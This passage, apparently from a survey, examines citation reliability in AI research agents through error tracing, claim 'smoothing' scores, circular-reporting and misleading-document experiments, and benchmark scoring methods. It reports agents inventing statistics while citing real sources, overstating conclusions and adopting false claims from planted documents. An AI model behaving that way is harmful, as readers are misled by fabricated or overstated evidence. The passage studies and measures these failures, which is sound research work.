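These figures are compatible because the orchestrator writes every sentence that the reader sees. All of its errors reach the report, but a researcher's error does so only if the orchestrator uses the faulty sentence. With recall of 58.7%, about 41 of every 100 sentences in AI-Q's reports lack adequate support from their citations. At an error rate of 30.9%, the orchestrator makes a mistake in about 31. If those 31 are all among the 41, the orchestrator accounts for three-quarters of the failures, which is not far from the measured share.

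The tracing rule also raises the orchestrator's share of the errors. The software checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first error it finds, so if a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, only the orchestrator's error counts. In TrajectoryKit, researchers made errors in half of their sentences, yet the software traced none of the final errors to them. The orchestrator probably failed on so many sentences that the software rarely went on to check the researchers' work. AI-Q's developers should therefore look first at the orchestrator, which accounts for 84.7% of the traced errors. But a perfect orchestrator would remove a smaller share, because some of the same sentences would still have earlier errors.

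Each system's errors need a different fix. About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator involved citations, and the rest were hallucinations. For MS-Agent's orchestrator, 99% involved citations, partly because some reports cited internal codes for the agents' notes instead of web pages. Readers can't use those codes, but ordinary software could probably replace many of them with the right web addresses.

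TrajectoryKit's problem is more serious. Hallucinations made up 95% of its final errors, and its orchestrator often cited a real source for a precise statistic it had invented. TrajectoryKit still scored about as well as MS-Agent on RACE, which does not measure whether sources support the claims citing them.

All of these figures depend on GPT-5 mini's judgment. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the software's label matched the label that human annotators settled on 76% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Two annotators working separately reached a kappa of 0.71, so people also find some of these cases difficult. The software and the annotators chose the same supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences. Those passages determine which agent the software tests next, and a trace through three agents has more chances to go wrong than a single test. Small differences between agents or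 error types could easily be noise, especially with only 20 tasks, but the large gap between AI-Q's orchestrator and researcher is probably real. Nobody checked the labels for the other two systems against human judgment. The tests also left out tables, where many reports put their numbers.

### VeriTrail's approach to the same problem

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) had already traced unsupported claims through processes with several writing steps. It takes one claim from the final text and checks it against each earlier layer, whereas Hirsch and colleagues test each agent's own sentence. VeriTrail doesn't check citations.

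Suppose a model summarizes each section of a long book, merges the section summaries into a few longer ones, and merges those into a final summary. VeriTrail breaks the final summary into claims and works backwards with each one:

1. A model selects sentences from the previous layer that strongly suggest the claim is true or false. It returns their identification numbers, so it can't invent a quotation, along with a summary of what they say.
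2. The model judges whether the selected evidence fully supports the claim. It works from the summary for intermediate layers and from the full passages for the original text.
3. If it does, VeriTrail moves to the texts behind the selected sentences. If it doesn't, VeriTrail looks behind everything it has just checked, in case the selection missed something.
4. The process ends at the original text, or earlier if a set number of checks in a row find no support.

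If the merged summaries support a claim but the section summaries don't, the error probably arose when the model merged the sections. If no layer supports the claim, the error probably arose in the final step.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail, running on GPT-4o, on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. When it stopped at the first failed check, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) was 84.6% on the book claims and 83.0% on the news claims. The best alternative, which retrieved the source passages most similar to the claim, scored 76.5% and 74.0%.

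With the early stop, VeriTrail caught 86.5% of the unsupported book claims, but more than half of the claims it flagged were supported. When it waited for three failed checks in a row before stopping, it caught only 70.8%, but about three-quarters of its flags were correct.

Merging was the main source of error here too. For the books, VeriTrail traced 47% of the unsupported claims it caught to the merging of section summaries, 32% to the final summary and 20% to the section summaries. The news system first extracted people, organizations and their relationships from the articles, then wrote reports on groups of them. Those reports were the likely source of 41% of the errors, compared with 22% for the final answer. These percentages are rough, because each version of VeriTrail caught an average of only about 24 unsupported claims for the books and 32 for the news. The human annotators judged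 only whether claims had support, not where errors began.

In both the book and news systems, an intermediate step caused more errors than the final one, unlike in AI-Q. AI-Q's orchestrator was also responsible for about 60 of the 73 hallucinations traced from its final reports, so the lack of citation checks in VeriTrail doesn't explain the difference. The reason may be that the book and news systems mostly condensed text, whereas an orchestrator writes a long analytical report and has more opportunity to add material from its training.

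### Two small changes to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues made two separate changes to AI-Q based on their diagnosis. AI-Q's researchers normally send the orchestrator a written note followed by raw snippets from the pages it cites. The first change removed the note and kept the snippets, because snippets were the most reliable material in the system and notes were the least reliable. The second kept the notes but added the sentence "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" to the orchestrator's instructions.

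They tested both on all 50 English tasks in DeepResearch Bench, a larger set than the 20 in the diagnosis, which is why the starting recall is higher here. The figures after ± are standard errors:

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
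| Instruction to use only cited information | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The gains in recall, which Hirsch and colleagues call substantial, could be due to chance. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between the original and the snippet version would be $\sqrt{3.9^2 + 4.1^2} \approx 5.7$ points, larger than the gain of 5.2. For the added instruction, the gain is 5.1 points and the standard error, calculated the same way, is 5.0. All versions answered the same questions, so comparing them task by task would probably be more precise, but the paper reports only a standard error for each version. The evidence that snippets improve precision is somewhat better, with a gain of 6.5 points and a standard error of about 3.6.

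The added instruction clearly changed how the orchestrator wrote. Uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of its errors. But citation errors as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%, so the combined share of the other two types, reliance on uncited input and insufficient citations, must have grown from about 22% to 47%. A drop in total errors would also raise this share, but probably not by this much. The orchestrator may often have added a citation that didn't cover the whole claim, when it should have found a better one or left the claim out.

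The unchanged RACE scores suggest that neither change made the reports noticeably worse to read or less complete. But RACE is a weak test of coverage, so some evidence may still have been lost. This is a particular concern with the instruction, because an orchestrator that avoids uncited information may drop a true and important finding whose citation a researcher lost. In the snippet version, the page nearly always supported the snippet, but the snippet may still omit a qualification that appears elsewhere on the page.

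Anthropic recommends another way to avoid the "game of telephone." Subagents save their work in files and send the lead agent only a reference, so other agents can read the full version instead of a summary. Anthropic offers this as practical advice, without figures on how much it improves citations.

Developers can also train subagents to write more reliable reports. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) points out that if training rewards every subagent whenever the final answer is right, it also rewards those that misled the main agent. In the paper's method, a judge model rates each subagent's report, so that a subagent isn't rewarded for a harmful report when the team succeeds or penalized for a helpful one when the team fails.

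On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the share of harmful reports fell from 12.9% before this training to 9.9% after it. When all agents shared the same reward, the share rose to 13.8%. The judge that rated the reports during training also measured these results, so some of the drop may come from the model learning to satisfy that judge. Every version of the system checked each subagent's report before the main agent saw it, so about one report in ten was still harmful after the check and the training.

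## Conclusions stronger than the evidence behind them

A report can mislead even when every sentence has a supporting citation. Suppose the agent in the four-day-week example finds three trials. Sick leave fell over six months in two trials at software firms but didn't change in the third, a council pilot. The agent describes the software trials accurately and cites the council's evaluation only for its method of counting absences. It concludes that a four-day week reduces sick leave, and links to the two software trials. A checker who opens those links will see that sick leave fell in both. The checker won't learn that the evidence is mixed without reading the council's evaluation, which the conclusion doesn't cite.

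Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett call this fault smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (October 2026). They count a claim as smoothed if it draws a conclusion from the evidence as a whole, some of that evidence supports at least part of it, and it is stronger or broader than the whole body of evidence allows. One-sided answers to debate questions are a related fault, but smoothing can affect answers to any question that requires an agent to weigh several sources.

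### Overstating a single source

The simplest overstatement involves one claim and one source. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, built ForceBench, a set of cited passages with two claims for each. One claim fits the passage, and the other is slightly too strong in one of five ways:

| What becomes stronger | What the passage supports | What the stronger claim states |
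|---|---|---|
| Relationship | A drug is associated with a side effect | The drug causes it |
| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | A result in children with prolonged seizures | The same result for all such patients |
| Time | A figure for a particular date | A current fact |
| Precision | One Ebola patient typically infects 1.5 to 2.0 others | The number is 2.0 |

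Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 198 pairs of claims, each with one accurate claim and one overstated one. When asked the usual question, whether the passage supports the claim, they scored the overstated claim as high as or higher than the accurate one in 47.2% of cases. When asked whether the evidence was strong enough for the wording, they did so in 24.5%. The researchers chose pairs that are hard to tell apart, so model judges probably do better on ordinary reports. Even so, a standard citation check is likely to pass some overstated claims.

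### How SmoothScore works

When a conclusion rests on many sources, a checker has to compare it with all of them. Singha Roy and colleagues automated this comparison in a method called SmoothScore:

1. GPT-5 mini extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, in the report's own words and with every hedge and condition.
2. For each conclusion, two agents read the full text of every document the report cites. A support agent collects passages that back the conclusion. A skeptic agent collects passages that contradict or limit it, and results that favor an alternative.
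3. GPT-5 mini identifies the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss. For the four-day week, these might include the type of job and the length of the trial.
4. It files each passage under the aspect it concerns, whichever side the passage favors. Evidence for and against the same point then sits together.
5. GPT-5 decides on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence. That change determines the score.

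| Score | Smallest adequate change |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat, leaving the conclusion largely as it is |
| 3 | Keep the general direction but change the scope, certainty or comparison |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The researchers call a score of 3 or more "material smoothing" and a score of 4 or 5 "severe". In the invented report, "a four-day week reduces sick leave" would probably score 4 if the council pilot was as large and careful as the other trials. "Sick leave fell at two software firms but not in a council pilot" would score 1.

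The judge weighs the passages rather than just counting them. One report predicted that a type of reinforcement learning in which software can check the answers would become "a mainstream component" of training reasoning models. The agents found 61 passages supporting this claim and 77 opposing it. The claim still scored only 2 because most of the opposing passages were about the method's limits, and a method with limits can still become mainstream.

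SmoothScore is based only on documents that the report cites, so a report can score well even if it covers the evidence poorly. If the agent had never cited the council's evaluation, the skeptic agent couldn't have found it, and the same conclusion might have scored better.

### Results for seven systems

The study used 125 questions from four existing sets, all of which required a report to draw on several documents. Four of the systems were general models with web search. The others were Google's Gemini Deep Research and two open research agents, DR Tulu and QUEST. These are the results for ResearcherBench, the largest set, with 65 questions about AI research:

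| System | Mean score | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or 5 | Documents per report | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27.4% | 2.3% | 9.9 | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 28.9% | 3.2% | 8.6 | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 51.5% | 3.6% | 18.8 | 0.9% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55.2% | 11.6% | 9.8 | 73.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 59.5% | 6.2% | 21.6 | 2.3% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61.3% | 7.1% | 17.4 | 0.5% |
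| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93.4% | 35.3% | 39.2 | not visible |

Results were similar on the other three sets. Across all four sets, Luna and Sol materially smoothed 23–32% of their conclusions, and Gemini materially smoothed 85–93%. Most of the affected conclusions scored 3, meaning their general direction was defensible but they left out an important condition.

The number of documents behind Gemini's reports probably doesn't explain its poor scores. Its reports drew on the most documents, which gave the skeptic agent more places to find a qualification, and systems that cited more documents did tend to smooth more. But when the researchers compared reports from the same system, the number of documents had almost no relationship to smoothing (rank correlation 0.03).

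The researchers describe three recurring patterns, without reporting how common each one is:

- **Unsupported combination.** One report stated that three ways of saving computation would together ensure that very large models could run without a matching increase in delay. Each had saved computation in some settings, but none of the evidence covered all three together. The claim scored 3.
- **Widened scope.** Another stated that image models built on self-attention, the mechanism behind today's language models, need far fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting. Some did well with less computation in particular comparisons. Others had as many parameters as their rivals or more, and could overfit more easily when data were scarce. The claim scored 4.
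- **Premature certainty.** A third stated that a method for training a shared model across institutions "fundamentally resolves" the differences between their data while "strictly preserving" privacy. The evidence showed that the method reduces both problems and eliminates neither. The claim scored 5.

The wording of a question may encourage an agent to leave out qualifications. A user who asks which of two methods "appears more promising and why" invites the agent to pick a winner, and the agent may then omit caveats that weaken its case. The researchers noticed this while reading examples but didn't test it by rewording questions.

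### How well people agree with the score

Two of the researchers scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. Their scores were identical on 58% of the claims and within one point on 96%. GPT-5's scores were identical to the first researcher's on 56% and within one point on 93%, so they were about as close to that researcher's scores as the second researcher's were.

Agreement is weaker on whether a claim is materially smoothed. The first annotator gave a score of 3 or more to 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored that high. If the same proportion held for Claude Sonnet 5, a person would confirm about 37 percentage points of its 59.5%, and might add some claims that GPT-5 had missed. The two annotators also disagreed fairly often (Cohen's kappa 0.62), so part of the problem is that the boundary is hard to draw.

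The ranking of systems looks more reliable than the percentages. The 73 claims came from Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini, and the first annotator ranked the three in the same order as GPT-5. But GPT-5 scored Gemini 1.33 points higher than Luna, while the annotator's gap was 0.75. GPT-5 was more lenient than the annotator towards Luna, another OpenAI model, and harsher towards the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked them in the same order but gave much higher scores throughout, including 2.88 for Luna, which GPT-5 scored at 1.71. SmoothScores from different judges are therefore not comparable.

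A separate test suggests that the evidence SmoothScore gathers is useful. Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their own ResearcherBench reports with web search switched off. When they received this evidence, their scores on expert-written rubrics rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 points when they received no extra material.

### Opening pages and reading them

Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited on ResearcherBench, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened no cited pages at all. For the cited pages it didn't open, it relied on snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 90 words.

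The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 is 2%, and Singha Roy and colleagues conclude that it engaged with its sources even less. But the 2% counts only the pages that Sonnet fetched in full as a separate step. According to their appendix, Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers couldn't see how much text the model had already received from the search. Sonnet may have read less of its sources than Luna did, but it may also have read far more.

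An agent may also open a page without reading all of it. QUEST visited 74% of the pages it cited and still smoothed more than half of its conclusions. When it visits a page, a second model reads the text and returns only the passages relevant to a goal that QUEST has stated. If that goal is to find evidence that sick leave fell, the second model may leave out the paragraph that limits the finding to office staff.

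The researchers tested whether reading sources in full helps by having Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports on 61 of the questions. In one version, the model received the complete text of every document its first report had cited, with web search off. In another, it searched as before but also received calibration instructions. These told it to state the conditions behind each result, point out disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion, and use conclusive language only where the sources clearly justified it. In a third, it received both the documents and the instructions.

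| Version | Luna, scored 3 or more | Sonnet 5, scored 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

The documents and instructions had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. For Luna, the instructions alone removed about 4 percentage points and the documents alone about 6, but both together removed 17. This makes sense, because a model has to see a condition before it can state it, and even then it may not mention it unless asked.

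Luna's original report recommended a layered design for training medical models across hospitals, combining several privacy techniques. The version with documents and instructions kept the recommendation but added that the sources didn't show it would eliminate the technical or legal barriers, and the score improved from 3 to 1. The same treatment helped less with a comparison of two papers, which scored 4 in the original, 1 with the documents alone, and 3 with the instructions added.

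The experiment has two practical limits. SmoothScore penalizes overstatement but not excessive caution, and the instructions ask for almost exactly the qualities it rewards. When the model had the documents, the new reports were 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as the originals, so the model didn't simply cut content, but the researchers didn't measure whether the reports were more useful. The models were also given the documents, and an agent that has to find, open and read them during a search might gain less.

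### Many pages with one weak origin

An agent can also overstate a conclusion by counting the same evidence several times. Suppose five websites report that sick days fell by a third in the council pilot, but the figure on all five traces back to an anonymous forum post whose writer was guessing. Together, the five pages are no stronger evidence than the post.

Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, tested whether models notice this kind of circular reporting. They wrote 100 scenarios about invented places, people and things, so no model could already know the answer. In each, the model received five pages that gave the same answer and showed which page cited which. All the citations led back to one of the five pages, a weak source such as a forum guess or a satirical article. The model had to answer the question and state how well established the answer was. In 96 matched scenarios,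 at least two independent primary records supported the claim, so a model that doubted everything would also do badly.

The wording of the weak origin often gives it away, so a model could pass without following the citations. In a second test, the researchers therefore wrote every page in the same neutral style. Each of the 100 pairs had one version in which the pages depended on a single origin and another in which they depended on two. The versions differed in only two citation links. The table shows how often each model called the claim established:

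| Model | Weak origin | Independent records | Neutral wording, one origin | Neutral wording, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
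| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

Five models almost never accepted a weak origin in the first test, but only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 reacted strongly to the citation links in the second. Haiku and Sonnet called most of the single-origin claims established when the wording no longer indicated a weak origin, so they had evidently been responding to the origin's text in the first test. In a further variation, where the original pages were worded as personal guesses, no model called more than 4% of the claims established, even with two separate origins.

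The models that made the most mistakes usually gave a reason for trusting the claim. Among the six worst models, 79% of the wrong answers cited agreement between several sources. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) likewise found that paraphrased repeats of the same evidence can sway a model's answer, although larger models were more stable.

Some models could identify the problem when asked directly but ignored it when writing an answer. GPT-4o flagged 97 of the 100 weak-origin cases, but when it answered from its own summary, without the pages, it called 76 of the claims established. Attaching its earlier label to the summary reduced this to 3, but the label has to be right. When a weaker model supplied the labels, the models that received them accepted 159 of the 164 weak claims with a wrong label and none of the 236 with a correct one. Each hand-off involved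 a single claim, so it is unclear how reliably labels would be kept in a report with dozens.

A research agent may not retrieve the page that would expose the problem. The researchers ran the open-source agent gpt-researcher on 30 scenarios with a simulated search engine, and it never retrieved the weak source where the claim originated, even when the search engine could return it. With GPT-4o-mini as its model, the agent presented all 30 claims as established. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it did so for none of them when the original source was available and for four when it wasn't, because the retrieved pages still listed their references and Haiku took these into account.

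Jiao and colleagues also collected 20 real cases of circular reporting and copying, including the hoax about the inventor of the electric toaster. Given only pages that repeated the false claim, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 as established and Claude Opus 4.8 presented one. Opus had an advantage because it sometimes recalled that a story was false. For ten cases, the researchers added the old, unsourced Wikipedia edit where the claim first appeared. GPT-4o-mini still presented seven of these as established, treating the edit as another source supporting the claim.

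### How common copies are and how much they should count

*LaunderBench* can't show how often agents meet this problem, because nearly all its pages are fictional. For news, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that 18.9% of a random sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017–2019 were near-copies of an article from another outlet. Most of the copies they checked came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication. The true share is probably higher, since the sample left out many articles that might have had a match. The figure measures how often apparent confirmation is worthless, not how often the news is wrong, since most of these copies presumably repeat accurate reporting.

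In an experiment with false claims about invented people, the same researchers gave models either one news report or three identical copies from different outlets. With three copies, the share of claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, both small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after one report and 76% after three copies, a difference that could be chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports used different wording. Software that looks for matching text can't recognize such rewrites. The researchers' copy detector found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the versions that three language models had reworded.

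Telling a model to count each source once seems an obvious remedy, but reports that share a source aren't always worthless copies. Three reporters at the same press conference share a source, yet one may catch another's mistake. For $k$ measurements with normally distributed errors of equal size, statisticians express the number of independent measurements they are worth as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

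where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Five exact copies ($\rho = 1$) are worth one measurement, five fully independent ones ($\rho = 0$) are worth five, and five with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7.

In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six yes-or-no reports from two sources, along with enough information to calculate the right probability. When told to count each source once, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744 cases where the reports' errors were independent. This moved their answers further from the right probability, because they discarded good evidence. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when errors were independent and better when the reports were exact copies. An agent therefore needs to know how reports are related before deciding how much to discount them.

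### One misleading document

An agent that trusts a single source too readily can also reach a false conclusion. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, using the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench. For each task, they generated documents supporting a conclusion they had confirmed was false. They added these to the material the agents could retrieve, without publishing anything on the web, and checked whether the final report endorsed the false conclusion.

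Researchers tested whether AI research agents would adopt false conclusions from misleading documents. None of the reports did so when the agents had no misleading document. With one such document, six combinations of open-source agents and models adopted the false conclusion in 54.7% of reports on average. Adding more misleading documents made little difference, with averages between 58% and 61%. Gemini Deep Research also adopted some of the false conclusions. These rates don't show how often agents are misled on the open web, because the researchers put a misleading document within reach for every task.

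Five models with web search, including the three that ran the open-source agents, had each checked every false document and classified it as misleading. As in *LaunderBench*, a model could reach the right judgment when asked and still not apply it while writing a report. Zhu and colleagues tried instructing the agent to verify important claims and having a second agent check the finished report. Each measure reduced the problem without eliminating it.

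## Measuring whether claims are supported

Two teams can measure how well the same report's claims are supported and get very different scores without either making a mistake. Scoring software usually splits the report into claims, identifies which ones need a citation, matches claims to citations, fetches the cited pages, checks whether each page supports its claim, and combines the results into one score. A choice at any of these steps can change the score by ten points or more.

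### One report, many scores

The invented report on the four-day week has 10 claims that need a citation. Eight have one citation each, and six of those citations support their claims. Suppose that one of the other two leads to a page with a different figure, and the last leads to an article behind a paywall. Each row after the first changes one choice:

| What the scorer does | Supported | Counted | Score |
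|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every cited claim | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| Leaves out the page it can't open | 6 | 7 | 86% |
| Counts whole sentences, one of which joins a supported claim to the one with the wrong figure | 5 | 7 | 71% |
| Reads only the start of each page and so misses the evidence for one claim | 5 | 8 | 63% |
| Finds support for one uncited claim in a source cited earlier | 7 | 9 | 78% |
| Counts both uncited claims as failures | 6 | 10 | 60% |

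Together, these choices can make a larger difference to the score. A scorer that counts the uncited claims as failures and reads only the start of each page would give this report 50% (5 of 10). One that uses the earlier citation and leaves out the paywalled article would give it 88% (7 of 8).

Splitting sentences into smaller claims usually reduces how much a single error lowers the score, but it can also inflate the score, because a supported sentence that names the council, the start date and the number of staff counts as three passes. Splitting is also hard to automate. For *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks, people marked every claim in two reports and found 7.2 per paragraph on average. GPT-5 found about six and GPT-5 mini between five and six, although their lists still covered about 90% of the claims that people had marked.

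Many checkers look only at claims with a citation attached. DEER tries to check the whole report by sorting claims into six types:

| Type | Where the claim's source is | Does DEER check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cited with the claim | Yes |
| B | Cited elsewhere in the same section | Yes |
| C | Cited in an earlier section | Yes |
| D | None needed, because the claim recaps the report | No |
| E | None needed for other reasons | No |
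| F | Unknown | No |

For types B and C, a model identifies the earlier sentences that the claim depends on and borrows their citations. If $C(s_i)$ is the set of citations attached to sentence $s_i$, and $R(s_i)$ is the set of earlier sentences it depends on, the set of sources to check is

$$V(s_i) = C(s_i) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s_i)} C(s_k)$$

Suppose the report cites the council's evaluation for the fall in sick days in the council pilot, then two sentences later says, without a citation, that the fall was small. DEER checks the second claim against the same evaluation. On 131 uncited claims, the citations borrowed in this way had a 71% overlap with the right ones (shared citations divided by all citations in either set). Taking every citation from the surrounding sentences found more of the right sources but added many irrelevant ones.

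DEER's main support score, claim factuality, is the share of type A, B and C claims that their sources support. A fabricated claim with no identifiable source is type F, so it doesn't lower this score. It lowers a separate score called "evidence coverage", which is the share of all claims that are type A, B or C. Despite its name, evidence coverage doesn't measure whether the agent found the relevant evidence, and it also falls when a report contains more recaps. Sorting claims into the six types is one of the weaker steps. GPT-5 mini's F1 score on it was only 68–69 out of 100, and a misclassified claim can end up in the wrong denominator.

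Pages that won't open can affect the measured support rate as much as uncited claims do. Two people checked 100 claims for DEER and found 82 supported and five unsupported. The other 13 apparently couldn't be checked, as the accuracy figures for the software are consistent with a test on 87 claims. The support rate is 94% if those 13 are left out and 82% if they are counted as failures.

If a scorer counts every cited page it can't open as a failure, it can unfairly penalize an agent for citing a paywalled article that supports its claim. But if the scorer leaves these pages out, an agent can improve its score by inventing a web address instead of citing a real page that doesn't support the claim. DEER reports the share of references it could open as a separate score, which at least lets readers see the problem.

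A scorer must also decide how much of each page to give the judge. When Han and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini only the extracts most relevant to a claim instead of the whole page, the cost fell from $3.46 to $0.95 per 1,000 claims, but the model's F1 score for judging support also fell, from 91.6 to 87.3.

In a more detailed test, the judge was given two extracts of about 1,000 tokens each, and its verdicts matched people's on 77.0% of the claims. People found 94% of the claims supported, so a judge that accepted every claim would have matched them on 94%. Most of the judge's mistakes must therefore have been rejections of supported claims, and its error rate implies that it marked only 71–83% of the claims as supported. Han and colleagues chose this cheap setting for checking large numbers of claims, so DEER's scores may understate how often sources support reports.

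How the judgments are combined can also change the result. Suppose a short report has two citations, both good, and a long report has 20, of which 10 are good. The average of the two reports' scores is 75%, but only 55% of all the citations are good. The average is the score a user can expect from a typical report, while the pooled figure gives more weight to long reports.

### DeepTRACE's two grids

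DeepTRACE, the method of Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, compares every statement in an answer with every source the answer lists. This is expensive, at about 80,000 comparisons for their study, but it shows whether a better source was available. Here are its citation and support grids in one table, for four statements from a version of the invented report:

| Statement | Council's evaluation | Report on the software trials | News article |
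|---|---|---|---|
| Sick days fell by 4% in the pilot | Cited, supports | – | Supports |
| Sick leave fell at both software firms | – | Supports | Cited |
| Both software trials lasted six months | – | Cited, supports | Supports |
| The effect lasts for years | Cited | – | – |

If $C$ is the citation grid and $S$ the support grid, with a 1 for each mark and a 0 elsewhere, the two main scores are

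$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum C \odot S}{\sum C} \qquad \text{citation thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C \odot S}{\sum S}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the grids cell by cell, which leaves a 1 only where a source is both cited and supportive. In the example, four cells have a citation, five have support and two have both. Citation accuracy, which is the same as citation precision, is 2/4, or 50%. Thoroughness is 2/5, or 40%.

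The second statement is misattributed because it cites the news article, but the report on the software trials is the source that supports it. No listed source supports the fourth statement, so citing a different one wouldn't help. Low thoroughness isn't necessarily a fault. The first statement's citation supports it, but the statement still lowers the thoroughness score because it doesn't also cite the news article.

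The researchers put 303 questions to the systems and recorded the results as of August 27, 2025. Of these questions, 168 were on debated issues and 135 came from specialists in various fields:

| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 54.7% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 63.1% |
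| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 80.1% |
| YouChat ARI | 39.3% | 96.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with ordinary web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 69.7% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put the deep research systems' citation accuracy at 40–80%. GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored below that range. The paper gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in the table, and either figure could be a misprint. YouChat ARI listed almost 200 sources per answer and cited nearly every source that supported a statement, along with many that didn't.

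DeepTRACE also reports the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, from 12.5% for GPT-5 deep research to 97.5% for Perplexity. These figures are hard to trust. Perplexity's average answer had about 30 statements and six citations, and 58% of the citations were accurate, so three or four per answer should have supported their statements. But only about seven statements per answer counted as relevant, and a rate of 97.5% means that almost none of them had a supporting source. For both figures to be right, nearly all the accurate citations would have to be attached to statements that the software classified as irrelevant, such as introductions.

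For three of the seven systems, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones add up to exactly 100%. The definitions don't require this, so the researchers may have miscalculated one of the two. The citation accuracy figures don't show the same pattern.

Some of the debate questions invite one-sided answers. For example, a direct answer to "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" would list reasons why it can't. The score therefore partly measures whether a system challenges a slanted question. In an example from Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, GPT-5's agent argued one side or the other of the same debate, depending on how the user framed it. This is a problem for someone who doesn't notice the slant in their own question.

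The test is also easy to pass, because a single opposing sentence is enough no matter how much opposing evidence exists. SmoothScore tests balance more strictly by comparing a conclusion with all the evidence the report cites.

### Why FACT scores are higher

DeepResearch Bench scores citations with a method called FACT, which often gives much higher scores than DeepTRACE. Rao and colleagues report that FACT scores range from 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent to 94% for Claude with web search.

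FACT uses a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract each cited statement from a report, pair it with the web address it cites, and remove pairs that repeat the same fact from the same page. Software then fetches each page, and the judge decides whether it supports the statement. The score is the share of supported pairs in each report, averaged over all tasks. A report with no pairs scores zero.

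Du and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with people's on 100 pairs. The verdicts matched on 96% of the pairs that people considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported. Errors at those rates would change the research agents' scores by only about three points, so they can't explain the gap with other studies.

The range of 78–94% leaves out lower scores. Du and colleagues tested 16 systems in April and May 2025, and the four research agents among them scored between 78.0% and 90.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ordinary web search scored 94%. Among the other models with web search, the lowest score was 39.4%, from one of Perplexity's Sonar models.

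A report can also score a high percentage because it has few citations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about 10 supported pairs per task and fewer than one unsupported pair. Gemini Deep Research scored 81% with 111 supported pairs per task, which implies roughly 25 unsupported ones. Gemini's reports give readers far more evidence but also many more bad citations to find.

FACT's most important limit is that it ignores claims without citations. It measures citation precision, which can be far higher than recall. On the English tasks from this benchmark, for example, AI-Q had 87.6% precision and 64.5% recall. A FACT score of 80–90% therefore probably overstates how much of a report is supported.

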